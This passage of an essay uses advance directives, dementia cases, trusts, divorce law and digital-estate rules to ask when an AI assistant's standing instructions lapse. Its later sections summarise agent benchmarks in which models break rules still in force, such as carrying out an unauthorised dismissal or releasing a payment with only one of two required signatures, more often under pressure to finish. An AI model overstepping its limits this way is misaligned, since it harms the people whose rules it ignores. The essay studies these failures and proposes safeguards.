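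This evidence was weak. A Jehovah's Witness can want resuscitation and still refuse blood, and Mrs W had not given her children power over life-sustaining treatment. The doctor gave more weight to her first answer because the second sounded recited, but people often express lifelong beliefs in set phrases. He had also concluded at first that she had the capacity to refuse. Still, if Poole had wrongly upheld the refusal, Mrs W could have died for a belief she no longer held.

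A judge in Wales applied this approach in November 2025, in a case observed by Kitzinger (2025). A woman, now 90 and living with dementia, had signed a document in 2023 refusing all hospital treatment. After an unhappy summer in a nursing home, she was eating better and had been singing along to music. The judge found her refusal invalid, noting that she had often acted against it. She had gone along with a hospital admission and now said such decisions were up to the nurses.

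Her lawyer also argued that she had not foreseen her present circumstances, because she had believed she was dying of cancer. But the document may have been wrong from the beginning. Her daughter said her mother had refused to have it read back and had signed it to get the nurse out of the house.

Kitzinger has an advance refusal of her own and fears that her future self might undo it. One reader of her report described a mother whom dementia had made unusually compliant. The mother agreed to go to hospital, which she had refused in writing, but changed her answer as soon as the reader reminded her of this. Agreeing to someone else's suggestion is therefore weaker evidence of a new wish than asking for something unprompted. Her answer after the reminder is weak evidence for the same reason, since she may have been complying with her child instead of the doctor.

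Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and give treatment that a patient refused in advance. Ruck Keene describes how a hospital fed Brenda Grant by tube for 22 months despite her written refusal, and paid her family £45,000. In *Re AB* (2025), nobody showed a brain-injured man's refusal to his doctors for nearly four months. They then treated him for another nine months before a court ruled that the refusal was valid and applied to his treatment.

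### Why an end date can be dangerous

Under English law, an advance refusal of treatment does not need to be renewed. Ruck Keene uses the case of XB to show what can go wrong when one has an expiry date. XB had motor neurone disease and could communicate only by moving his eyes. He wanted doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment once he could no longer communicate. His form, which came from the internet, had a "valid until" box, and a professional filled in a date without discussing it with him.

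By the time a dispute about the form reached court, the end date written on it was only days away and XB could no longer make a new refusal. The judge ruled before that date that he had never meant to set a time limit. If she had decided otherwise, the refusal would have expired when he needed it, while he was still aware of what was happening. A review date with no end date would have been safer.

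Germany also considered a time limit. *Living wills*, by the German bioethics centre DRZE, describes a draft law under which a directive had to be less than five years old unless its author had confirmed it after a new medical consultation. In 2009, parliament chose a law that set no expiry date for directives. Under that law, now section 1827 of the Civil Code, the patient's representative must check whether the written instructions fit the patient's current life and treatment situation and, if they don't, work out what the patient would want.

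Vague directives are hard to apply under this test, so the German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Die Textbausteine für eine schriftliche Patientenverfügung* advises people to describe specific situations and treatments. The ministry also offers wording about what should happen if the patient's gestures or looks later suggest a different wish. Deciding this in advance is useful, even if the answer can't bind everyone. German law lets people revoke a directive informally at any time, but lawyers disagree about whether someone who has lost capacity can still do so.

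### The Dutch euthanasia case

In 2016 a doctor in The Hague, in the Netherlands, euthanised a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, relying on her earlier written request. According to DutchNews.nl (2020), she had also written that she wanted to die when she felt the time was right, but by the time the doctor acted she could no longer decide that. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, but she still sat up and seemed to draw back during the procedure, and her son-in-law pushed her down.

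The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the ruling that the doctor had acted with due care. It said doctors may interpret a request using both its wording and other evidence of what the patient meant. The patient's behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if it shows their condition is not the one the request describes. The doctor must also find that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, so a contented patient like Margo would not qualify even if her request were clear.

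These conditions make sense because the request permits a doctor to act but doesn't require it, and acting on it is irreversible. The court's acceptance of sedation is harder to defend. The court said doctors may give medication beforehand because patients with dementia can behave irrationally or unpredictably. But a sedated patient has less chance to show that she objects, and her objection might be evidence that the request no longer applies.

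### How stable treatment wishes are

Two reviews seem to disagree about how stable end-of-life preferences are. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients, and in ten of them at least half of the patients changed their wishes.

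Much of the difference may come from how often researchers asked. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change at any point. Among the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing their answers, while the length of the study made no clear difference.

The noise that affects other surveys of preferences would produce a similar pattern. If each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, 18% of patients whose wishes never changed would appear to have changed them after two rounds, and 52% after seven. Murali and colleagues analyzed only 15 studies, so they could easily have missed an effect of time. They also linked changes in preference to low mood, recent hospital stays and misunderstandings about the illness, so some changes were probably real but temporary.

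The stability of people's preferences also depends on what they are asked. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated six aims three times over 24 weeks. Only 61% were consistent about whether extending life was important, while at least 80% were consistent about each of the other aims, such as comfort and independence. A directive that states broad aims may therefore stay accurate for longer than one that only accepts or refuses life-prolonging treatment. None of this shows how wishes change in people whose dementia is too advanced for them to answer.

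Relatives can't always predict what a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) combined 16 studies in which patients and the people chosen or likely to decide for them answered the same hypothetical questions. The decision-makers predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them. An old directive may therefore be better evidence than a relative's guess, even if the patient has had some doubts since writing it.

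### Required reconsideration before surgery

The best time to check a directive is while the patient can still answer, and doctors have a clear opportunity to do so before an operation. A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to try to restart a patient's heart or breathing. But anaesthesia often involves a breathing tube and drugs that are also used in resuscitation. If the anaesthetic stops the patient's heart, staff can often restart it. A patient who refused resuscitation while imagining a slow death on a ward may not have meant to refuse it during an operation.

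Some hospitals used to suspend do-not-resuscitate orders automatically during surgery. In 1991 Cohen and Cohen proposed *required reconsideration* instead, and American organisations of surgeons and anaesthetists later adopted this approach. Before the operation, a doctor discusses the order with the patient, or with their representative if the patient lacks capacity. The patient can suspend the order, allow only certain resuscitation procedures, or ask the team to treat problems that are likely to be brief and reversible. They also agree when the original order will apply again, often once the patient has recovered from the anaesthetic.

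In this case, an event triggers the reconfirmation. The patient may not have considered such an operation when giving the instruction, though the operation itself does not suggest that they have changed their mind. An assistant could also reconfirm instructions before an unusual day. If Bridget has told it never to interrupt her meetings, it should ask her on the morning of her son's operation whether that rule applies that day.

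### When an assistant's user loses capacity

Suppose Bridget's father, Frank, tells his assistant at 70 never to send money to a stranger who phones him, even if he later insists. At 80 he has mild dementia and asks it to send a caller $5,000. The assistant can't reliably judge whether he still has capacity. Even Mrs W's doctor, a specialist in the care of older people, changed his mind about her capacity within hours. English law also presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice alone doesn't prove that they lack it.

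Frank would do better to agree in advance to a safeguard that doesn't depend on a diagnosis. For example, the assistant could hold any payment of more than $500 to someone new for 24 hours and tell Bridget about it during that time. This keeps the useful part of a Ulysses contract and delays a genuine payment by only a day.

His permissions need a different arrangement. Under traditional agency law, an agent's authority ends when the principal loses capacity, so legislators created lasting powers of attorney that continue afterwards. Someone with legal authority over Frank's affairs should renew his permission to order groceries, because he might go without food if it lapsed. His own "yes" may mean little if he now agrees to most suggestions, so the assistant should ask him what he would like to eat rather than whether to keep ordering the same things.

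The disagreement between Dworkin and Dresser also applies to preferences. Frank, a lifelong vegetarian, now asks for a ham sandwich. If he avoided meat because he disliked the taste, his new taste should be followed. If he avoided it for religious reasons, Dworkin would give weight to the old commitment and Dresser to the present request. Even an assistant that has his reason on file should leave the decision to Frank and the people who care for him.

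None of this gives an assistant grounds to hold Bridget to what she used to want. If she has been a vegetarian for 20 years and orders a steak, the assistant can mention the old preference once in case she has ordered the wrong dish. When she confirms, the assistant should send the order and update its record, without treating her change of mind as a symptom.

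## Wills and trusts: instructions that outlive the person who gave them

A will takes effect only when its author dies, so nobody can ask the author what to do when it is unclear how the will applies. In a *trust*, the creator hands property to a trustee, who must use it on the creator's terms for other people or for a charity. This arrangement can raise the same difficulty for centuries. Lawyers call the power of the dead over property *dead-hand control*, and one of the oldest limits on it restricts how long it can last.

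### A limit measured in lives

English courts developed the *rule against perpetuities* at the end of the 17th century, according to the official notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*. The rule concerns gifts that depend on a future event. In its traditional form, such a gift is valid only if it is certain from the start that the event will either happen or become impossible within 21 years of the death of somebody already alive (a "life in being").

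Suppose Bridget's father, Frank, leaves a cottage to "the first of my grandchildren to reach 25". Bridget is his only child, and her son is five when Frank dies. The boy will probably inherit in 20 years, but the traditional rule requires a judge to consider what else could happen:

1. The boy dies at the age of ten.
2. Bridget has a daughter the following year.
3. Bridget dies when her daughter is two.
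4. The daughter turns 25 some 23 years after Bridget's death, which is two years too late.

The gift fails immediately because this sequence is possible. It would have been valid if Frank had written "21", because any child of Bridget's who reaches 21 must do so within 21 years of her death.

England now uses a fixed period of 125 years under the 2009 Act, whatever the document says. According to a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press, the "wait and see" principle also applies, so a court no longer strikes out a gift because of an unlikely sequence of deaths. Under these rules, Frank's grandson could have the cottage at 25.

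Many American states have gone much further. Texas has extended its limit to 300 years, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026*. Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to 500 for trusts created since August 2025. Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* says this lets the state compete for business with more than 30 others that had already lengthened their limits. Alaska, Delaware and South Dakota are among the states that let trusts last forever, according to the encyclopedia article *Dynasty trust*.

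These changes are weak evidence that people should be able to control property long after they die. The law professor Ray Madoff, quoted in ABA Journal's *States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says*, attributes them to states' wish to attract business, encouraged by banking lobbyists, and to a federal tax exemption that made long trusts attractive. Some of the changes may be unlawful. *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* points out that nine state constitutions ban "perpetuities", yet five of those states have statutes that allow perpetual trusts.

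### Changing the terms of a charity

Charitable trusts can generally last forever, so courts need a way to update them. Under the doctrine of *deviation*, a judge may set aside an instruction about how to run the trust if circumstances the founder didn't expect mean that following it would defeat the trust's purpose. *Cy-près*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", lets a court change the purpose itself when the original one has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), for example, a Massachusetts court took money left for campaigning against slavery and redirected it to educating freed slaves, because the United States had since abolished slavery.

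Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth roughly $10 million to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, California. Shell bought the oil company four years later, and the trust was soon worth more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, so the San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court to let it spend some in poorer counties nearby. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen the windfall. The court refused in 1986 because the trust could still do useful work in Marin, and doing more good elsewhere was not a ground for cy-près.

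Albert Barnes gave much more detailed instructions. He had built a famous collection of paintings at Merion, outside Philadelphia, as part of a school of art, and he directed that every picture stay exactly where it was after his death, which came in 1951. By the early 2000s the Barnes Foundation was running out of money, and donors offered to help if it moved to central Philadelphia. A Pennsylvania judge approved the move in 2004 as a deviation, after considering whether the foundation could save itself by selling other property. The new gallery opened in 2012 and reproduces the old arrangement.

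The judge set aside Barnes's precise instruction because he believed that staying in Merion would ruin the school. Buck's broad instruction remained in force because her trust could carry out her purpose with money to spare. Moving Barnes's pictures served his purpose if he only wanted to teach people about art, but defeated it if he also wanted to keep them away from Philadelphia's art establishment, which he despised.

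Deviation is the safer model for an assistant. If Bridget's supermarket closes, the assistant can propose buying the same groceries elsewhere, but it should not decide that her $60 a week would do more good in another household.

### Divorce and the forgotten form

Courts judge charities case by case, but for ordinary families, legislatures often set a default that applies automatically after a life event. Divorce typically cancels gifts to a former spouse in a will, and by 2018 some 26 US states had extended this to life insurance and pensions by adopting laws similar to a national model. The drafters thought that a divorced person who left an ex-spouse's name on a form had probably done so from "inattention", not "intention".

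In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), the US Supreme Court considered Minnesota's version. Mark Sveen bought life insurance in 1998 and named his wife, Kaye Melin, as beneficiary, with his two children from an earlier marriage as the alternates. Minnesota passed its law in 2002. The couple divorced in 2007, and Sveen died in 2011 without having changed the form. Melin argued that applying the law to an older policy violated the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts.

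The children won by eight votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan gave three reasons why the law did not substantially impair the contract. First, the law usually carried out the policyholder's wishes, because "most divorcees do not aspire to enrich their former partners" (reprinted in Oregon State University's *The Contracts Clause*). Second, policyholders could not count on their choice of beneficiary surviving a divorce, since divorce courts could already change it. Third, anyone who disagreed with the default could restore the ex-spouse by sending in a form.

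Justice Neil Gorsuch found the Court's reasoning inconsistent, as Howe explains in *Court rejects constitutional challenge to state law on insurance policies after divorce*. The law assumes that people forget to update their insurance forms, yet the Court relied on them to remember to file a new one. The objection has some force, because a man who wants his ex-wife to stay on the policy has already named her and may see no reason to do it again. Sveen may have been such a man, since Melin testified that they had repeatedly agreed to remain each other's beneficiaries, according to the Cato Institute.

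Even so, the default can reduce mistakes. Suppose 80 of 100 divorced policyholders want the ex-spouse removed, 20 want them kept, and half of those who must file a form to get what they want do so. If the old choice continues after divorce, 40 ex-spouses are paid against the policyholder's wishes. If divorce cancels it, only 10 are wrongly cut out. Even if none of the 20 files a new form, cancelling produces half as many mistakes as continuing. Cancelling would then be the worse rule only if wrongly cutting out an ex-spouse did more than twice as much harm as wrongly paying one.

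In *Egelhoff v. Egelhoff* (2001), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for an employer's pension and life insurance. According to the opinion on FindLaw, David Egelhoff, a Boeing employee, died just over two months after his divorce, following a car accident. His ex-wife was still the named beneficiary and received $46,000 of life insurance. His children sued under Washington's revocation law and lost because a federal law on employee benefits overrode it. That law requires administrators to pay whoever the plan documents name, and the Court did not want them to have to learn the rules of 50 states.

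Two months of silence after a divorce is weak evidence that Egelhoff wanted his ex-wife to have the money. The ruling gives more weight to the needs of the people making the payment, who can read a form more easily than they can track a marriage. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer noted that the pension form named "Donna R. Egelhoff wife", and that after the divorce no such person existed. Like Bridget's mention of nursery, the word "wife" recorded the probable reason for the choice, but the administrators didn't have to act on it.

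### When marriage cancels a will

According to Mondaq, marriage or a civil partnership in England cancels a person's existing will unless it states that they made it expecting to marry a particular person. If they die without making a new will, the law divides their estate, and the new spouse gets all or most of it if it is modest.

In 2023 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, consulted for a second time on the rule that marriage cancels an existing will. It did so because it suspected that opinions had shifted, according to its *Modernising Wills Law Summary* (2025). In May 2025 it recommended abolishing the rule. One concern was predatory marriage, in which somebody marries a vulnerable person to inherit from them. A person with dementia may understand enough to marry but not enough to make a new will. The wedding then cancels the old will, and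 the victim can't replace it.

Boodle Hatfield's *Modernising Wills* objects that without the rule that marriage revokes a will, more estates would pass under outdated wills that leave out the new spouse, who would have to go to court for support. Summerton (2025), in *Should Marriage/Civil Partnerships Still Revoke a Will?*, considers abolishing the rule sensible and the right to claim support in court adequate protection. Most US states compromise by giving a new spouse a set share and leaving the rest of the will intact.

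| Event | What the law assumes | Who loses if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce, many US states | The owner no longer wants the ex-spouse to benefit | An ex-spouse the owner meant to provide for |
| Marriage, England | The whole will is out of date | Children, friends or charities named in it |
| Marriage, most US states | The new spouse should have a share | The other heirs, but only by that share |

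The American marriage rule looks best because it does limited damage when its assumption is wrong, and because it changes only the part of the will that the marriage probably affected.

All these laws are based on guesses about what the owner would have wanted, because nobody can ask the owner, but an assistant can usually ask its user. If Bridget had told her assistant to share her location with her husband, a divorce would be a good reason to stop sharing and ask her, but a poor reason to delete the instruction without telling her.

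### Why obey the dead at all

Living people benefit when courts honour wills, because they can save for their children or give to a hospital with some confidence that the money will go where they intended. This argument works even if the dead can't be harmed. Dworkin's view that critical interests can outlive a person supports a stronger duty to the dead themselves. But neither argument requires obedience forever. Few donors would give less today because a judge might revise their terms in 200 years.

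One reason to free the living from the instructions of the dead is that the dead can't learn anything new. Jefferson thought one generation had no right to bind the next even by law, and a private owner has a weaker claim than a legislature. Another concern is wealth. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, argues that perpetual trusts revive a problem English law had already faced with the fee tail, which kept land in one family for generations. Courts eventually let the living owner escape the fee tail through a lawsuit that everybody knew was a formality.

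A human executor can also refuse. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and Brod published them instead, including *The Trial*. Readers' gratitude doesn't prove that Brod was right. But Brod said he had warned Kafka he would refuse, so Kafka's wish may have been less firm than his note.

Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, explain what would disappear if an AI agent carried out a will. In their imaginary system, the agent runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, and no relative or court can override the agent. Visitors to their website drafted instructions for such an agent in an interview with an AI. One said, "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive," and asked the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch any bad ones.

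The photo instruction would do little harm if it ran for a century. But an unstoppable agent with a large fund would let a dead person keep control of the money, with no judge to apply cy-près and no executor to refuse, as Brod did. Hu and Long's interview includes a question about what may terminate the agent, which is sensible for any instruction meant to outlast its author. But the author can't foresee every reason for stopping, so a living person should also have the power to end the instruction.

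### Authority after death

Bridget's instructions to her assistant resemble a *power of attorney*, not a will. A power of attorney is a document that lets one person act for another, and it normally ends at death. Alper Law's *What Happens to a Power of Attorney After Death?* explains that in Florida no wording can extend it past that point. The executor, the person responsible for settling the estate, then takes over. So if Bridget wants her sister to receive her photos after she dies, telling the assistant is not enough. She should put that wish in her will or use whatever tool the company holding the photos provides.

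Legal systems differ on whether an agent's authority ends when the principal dies and the agent doesn't know. According to LibreTexts' *Termination of Agency Relationship*, it ends automatically even then. Under the American *Restatement of Agency*, the agent's actual authority ends only once the agent has notice of the death. In a 2025 case described by Alburo Law, the Philippine Supreme Court treated an agent's acts after the principal's death as void. But the country's civil code makes exceptions, including one that protects outsiders who dealt in good faith with an agent unaware of the death.

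American banking law applies a version of the notice rule to cheques. A bank may keep paying a customer's cheques until it learns of the customer's death and has had a reasonable chance to act. For ten days after the death, even a bank that knows of it may pay cheques the customer wrote beforehand, unless someone with a claim to the account objects. An assistant could likewise treat orders already under way when a person dies as it treats those under way when a permission expires.

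The question is becoming more urgent now that ChatGPT's new Wallet feature lets its agents make purchases for a user (Bonk, 2026, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*).

### Accounts, scheduled tasks and payments

Nearly every US state has adopted a version of a model law on digital assets from 2015, the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. It sets an order of priority for deciding who may see a dead person's accounts:

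1. The user's choice in the company's own online tool, if it has one.
2. The user's will or a similar document.
3. The company's terms of service.

An executor can also ask the company to close an account. But the law mainly covers access to records and has no specific rule for a scheduled task that keeps sending messages or an agent that keeps buying things. Closing the account should stop the assistant's tasks, but not a subscription the assistant has already taken out with another company.

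Some companies offer the kind of tool that the law gives priority. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets users choose a period of inactivity, from 3 to 18 months, after which Google notifies people they have named and can delete the account. Apple lets a chosen contact apply for access to the account with an access key and a death certificate, but does not give that person the user's saved passwords or payment details. Neither tool was designed to wind up an agent's work. An agent could delay Google's process if its daily use of Bridget's email made her account look active.

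Families often resort to using a dead relative's passwords. Tang and Wu warn in *How to prepare your online life for your death* that a list of passwords is only the first step towards managing somebody's accounts. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 forbid users to share their login details, so a widower who sensibly signs in to cancel his wife's scheduled tasks could be breaching those terms. AI companies would do better to let users name a person who can stop an agent without reading the user's conversations.

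The assistant also has to find out about the death. Bridget's silence is poor evidence that she has died, since she may be in hospital or on holiday. A message saying she has died could come from a thief. Hu and Long's imaginary system lets others challenge a report of death, and any verified sign of life from the user overrides it. A real assistant could suspend spending and outgoing messages after a credible report, because Bridget can restore them in a minute if she is alive. The company should require a death certificate before it deletes anything or gives anyone her data.

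Bridget's restrictions should remain in force after her death, even though her permissions end. If she told the assistant never to discuss her illness with her brother, it should keep following that instruction. The executor will still need a list of unfinished orders, subscriptions and scheduled tasks, which the assistant can prepare without including her private conversations.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers whether an agent whose owner has died should end, go free or pass to an heir, and its fictional standard adopts inheritance. For a household assistant, ending the old permissions is simpler. Bridget's son will still need groceries, but her partner can set a new limit from a new account, based on what the two of them now need.

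A simulation of Bridget could repeat that she wanted $60 of groceries a week, but it would be drawing on the same records whose age is in doubt. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) studied online discussions of AI advisers that developers had built from a dead expert's books, interviews and speeches. One commenter raised the same problem, expecting the expertise to be obsolete within a year or two, and others disputed who had the right to keep the adviser working.

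## Acting on a doubtful instruction: apply, suspend, ask or retire

While Bridget is alive, her assistant can usually ask her about an instruction it doubts. But a question isn't always worth her time, and she may not answer before the assistant has to act. It has six choices:

| Choice | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Apply the instruction | The doubt is slight and a mistake would be cheap |
| Apply it and tell the user | The user can still undo the action after reading the message |
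| Suspend it | Acting could do lasting harm and waiting does little |
| Ask | The doubt is serious and the user can answer in time |
| Replace it | The user has given or approved a new version |
| Retire it | The user has withdrawn it, or its purpose has plainly gone |

Suppose Bridget's partner starts doing a big shop on Saturdays, and the assistant puts the chance that she no longer wants its weekly order at 30%. Returning an unwanted order would take her 20 minutes, and a missing order would mean a 40-minute trip to the shop. The average losses are:

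- **Order:** 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes
- **Don't order:** 0.7 × 40 = 28 minutes
- **Ask:** 1 minute

Asking is best, but if Bridget is on a flight and can't answer before the supermarket's deadline, the assistant should place the order and send her a message saying so. If the message lets her cancel four out of five unwanted orders, the average loss falls to 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.2 minutes, plus a few seconds of reading. That is nearly as good as asking, and she doesn't have to reply if she wants the food.

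When she can't undo the action, however, the assistant should wait for her answer. If she would lose 100 hours to a mistake, even a 1% chance of making it means losing an hour on average.

### What people want from an unsure assistant

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied which replies people prefer when a stored preference may have changed. In one example, a user says she likes savoury food. She later mentions exploring local bakeries, which makes the preference uncertain, and eventually says she has come to enjoy something sweet, which revises it. The researchers showed each of 500 conversations in five languages to three people, who chose between replies that handled the preference differently.

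| Reply | Preference established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the old preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Switches to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Even after newer evidence had replaced the preference, people chose a reply that simply switched only about a quarter of the time. They chose replies that asked, checked or offered options 68% of the time. An assistant that is fairly sure Bridget has changed her mind should therefore still let her confirm it. But these people judged single conversations that weren't their own, so they didn't experience being asked such questions repeatedly.

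When a user's preference was uncertain or had been revised, eight AI models were much better at picking a good reply from four candidates than at writing their own. They picked a good reply 82% of the time for uncertain preferences and 84% for revised ones, though guessing would have scored 50%. When they wrote their own replies, they handled the preference acceptably 37% of the time on average when it was uncertain and 48% when it had been revised, compared with 83% when it was established. When they got it wrong, they usually acted on the old preference.

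When Dey and colleagues told the models which kind of reply to write, the models did so 95% of the time, so their main difficulty was choosing which kind to write. Better prompts helped little. Worked examples raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 percentage points but lowered it for established ones by 3.4, because the models became more cautious about everything. Picking the best of five replies hardly helped either, perhaps because most of the five made the same mistake.

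Training worked better. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score of four open-weight models from 48% to 55.5%, and adding a reward for planning the kinds of reply people preferred raised it to 65.5%. Developers could also have separate software choose the kind of reply and have the model only write it.

### Agents that drop rules still in force

Agents at work often make the opposite mistake and ignore a rule that still applies. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks in fictional companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. A program checked the results against an average of about 13 criteria per task, including some for forbidden actions. The best model on the July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion in 36.2% of its attempts.

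That figure also reflects ordinary errors, since a single missed detail fails the whole attempt. In an earlier round, the leading models' scores roughly doubled when the researchers allowed one failure per attempt. In one case, a handbook said that only two named people could authorise a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it looked for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

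Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested whether agents break rules more often when they are under pressure to finish. Each of the 97 scenarios contained a task that the agent could complete only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared either in an internal document or in the user's own request. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to see the task through and sent automatic reminders whenever it stopped early. These are the average shares of runs in which 12 open models broke the rule:

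| Where the rule appeared | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used one of the company's work tools. In one task, Gemma 4 12B released a payment that had only one of its two required signatures, using a procedure meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the same rule, the model obeyed it through six reminders.

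These agents ignored valid documents, while coding agents usually obeyed outdated instruction files, perhaps because the text reached the models differently. Claude Code delivers its instruction file as a user message, whereas the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* opened the company's documents with a tool. But the user's request also stated which items the rule covered, and agents with only the document had to work that out, so delivery may not explain the whole gap. Models also varied widely. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 90%.

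An assistant should therefore put Bridget's restrictions directly into the model's instructions rather than in a file it has to look up. For the most serious rules, Panavas and colleagues recommend controls outside the model. A payment card with a weekly limit of $60 would stop a larger order even if the model's reasoning had led it to place one.

### Should permissions lapse more easily than restrictions?

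The comparison with agency law suggested a low bar for ending a permission and a high bar for lifting a restriction. The main argument for this asymmetry is that wrongly ending a permission is easier to fix. The assistant asks Bridget an unnecessary question, and she can correct the mistake immediately. If it wrongly drops "never share my address", it may share her address without her knowledge, and she can't undo that.

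The assistant's judgement is also less reliable when a restriction blocks what it is trying to do. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* read the rules and still found reasons to break them, most often the user's goal. A rule that doubt can only make the assistant more cautious would also protect against fraud. Someone who wants Bridget's address might send an email suggesting that she no longer minds sharing it, but the worst that email could do is prompt an unnecessary question.

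But if permissions keep ending and restrictions never do, the assistant becomes less useful every year. Illingworth's restriction to peer-reviewed work, for example, hid useful material for months. More expired permissions also mean more requests for approval, and people who see many requests stop reading them. Bridget might eventually grant one very broad permission just to stop the questions.

Ending a permission can also do serious harm. If an assistant has permission to reorder a user's heart medicine, ending it over a slight doubt could be far worse than ordering one box too many. Many instructions, like Bridget's meeting rule, are partly permissions and partly restrictions.

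Most of these objections apply to an asymmetry in which restrictions last forever without question. A better version lets the assistant question a restriction as readily as a permission, but has it wait for an answer before lifting the restriction. Illingworth's tool could have kept its rule and added, "I left out 14 preprints. Do you want to see them?" Before suspending a permission, the assistant should consider what would happen if it stopped acting. It can suspend the grocery order quickly because Bridget can shop for herself, but it should keep sending the medicine while it asks.

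Only someone with authority over a restriction can lift it, and that person isn't always the user. In some *HANDBOOK.md* tasks, the handbook's author had changed a rule by email, and an agent that followed the old text failed. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the rule belonged to someone other than the user, such as a customer who had refused contact, so the user could not lift it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and says models should follow it even if some people would object to the outcome. This ranking helps when instructions from different people conflict. But Bridget gave both the grocery permission and the nut allergy warning, so the ranking can't show which is more likely to have lapsed.

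The grocery permission contains a restriction as well, because it lets the assistant buy food but limits it to $60 a week. Doubt about either part should lead to less spending:

| What the assistant learns | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Bridget cancels two orders in a row | Suspend the permission and ask before the next order |
| Her usual groceries now cost $64 | Stay within $60 and ask whether to raise the limit |
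| Bridget says "$40 is enough now" | Replace the limit immediately |
| An email from the supermarket says her limit is now $100 | Keep the $60 limit |
| Her partner takes over all the food shopping | Suspend the permission, then retire it if she agrees |

### Recording the decision in memory

A decision to suspend or retire an instruction is useful only if the assistant remembers it the next time. CUPMEM, the memory system that the researchers behind *STALE* built, makes the decision when news arrives, before anyone asks a question that depends on it. A language model compares the news with stored items that it might affect and gives each one of four verdicts:

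| Verdict | What happens to the stored item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | It stays in use | Bridget changes jobs; her nut allergy is unaffected |
| Stale | It moves to the archive | A trip to Singapore is over |
| Replace | A new item takes its place | A user moves from Seattle to Portland |
| Unknown | The system stops relying on it but has no replacement | Bridget's son starts school, and the assistant doesn't know who takes him |

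"Unknown" is the most useful verdict for doubtful instructions because it stops the assistant from acting on the old rule without making it guess a new one. But none of the verdicts includes a date or event for restoring an item. A user with a broken leg would need one so that instructions suspended because of the injury resume when the leg heals.

CUPMEM was weaker on practical requests than its high overall score in the researchers' test suggests. It handled at least 75% of the loaded questions correctly, but only 32% of practical requests after a change on the same subject and 43% after a propagated change. A small model may still plan a journey by bike after the system has recorded that the user can't cycle.

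Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, use counting instead of a language model's verdict. Each record has a key, such as "preferred meeting time", and a value, such as "after 10". The system counts s observations that support the value and f that contradict it, then estimates the chance that the value still holds:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It revokes the record if either of these is true:

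- q is below 0.3 after at least five observations
- there are at least three outcomes for that key, and the recent success rate is below 34%

A record with ten supporting observations and no contradictions has a q of 11/12, or 0.92. It would take 25 contradictions to push q below 0.3, so the check on recent outcomes matters most for well-established habits. One success in three is just low enough to revoke a record. Revoked records go to an archive, and later evidence can bring them back.

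These thresholds suit evidence from behaviour, where a single odd choice means little, but they make no sense for direct statements. If Bridget says she has stopped eating meat, the assistant should act on that without waiting for her to say it three times.

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on simulated tasks in which the correct tool changed without warning. After a full reversal, a memory that kept every old record active succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for no memory at all and 95.0% for TEPA. Outdated memory was therefore worse than none. The paper gives a condition for when this happens:

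ξη > b

Here ξ is the chance that the system retrieves an outdated item, η is the chance that the assistant follows it, and b is the benefit of the memories that are still correct. Suppose the assistant retrieves an outdated item for 80% of requests and follows it half the time. That causes errors in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of requests. If its correct memories prevent errors in 25% of requests, Bridget would be better off with memory turned off. Cutting ξ to 30% would reduce these errors to 15% of requests and make the memory worth having.

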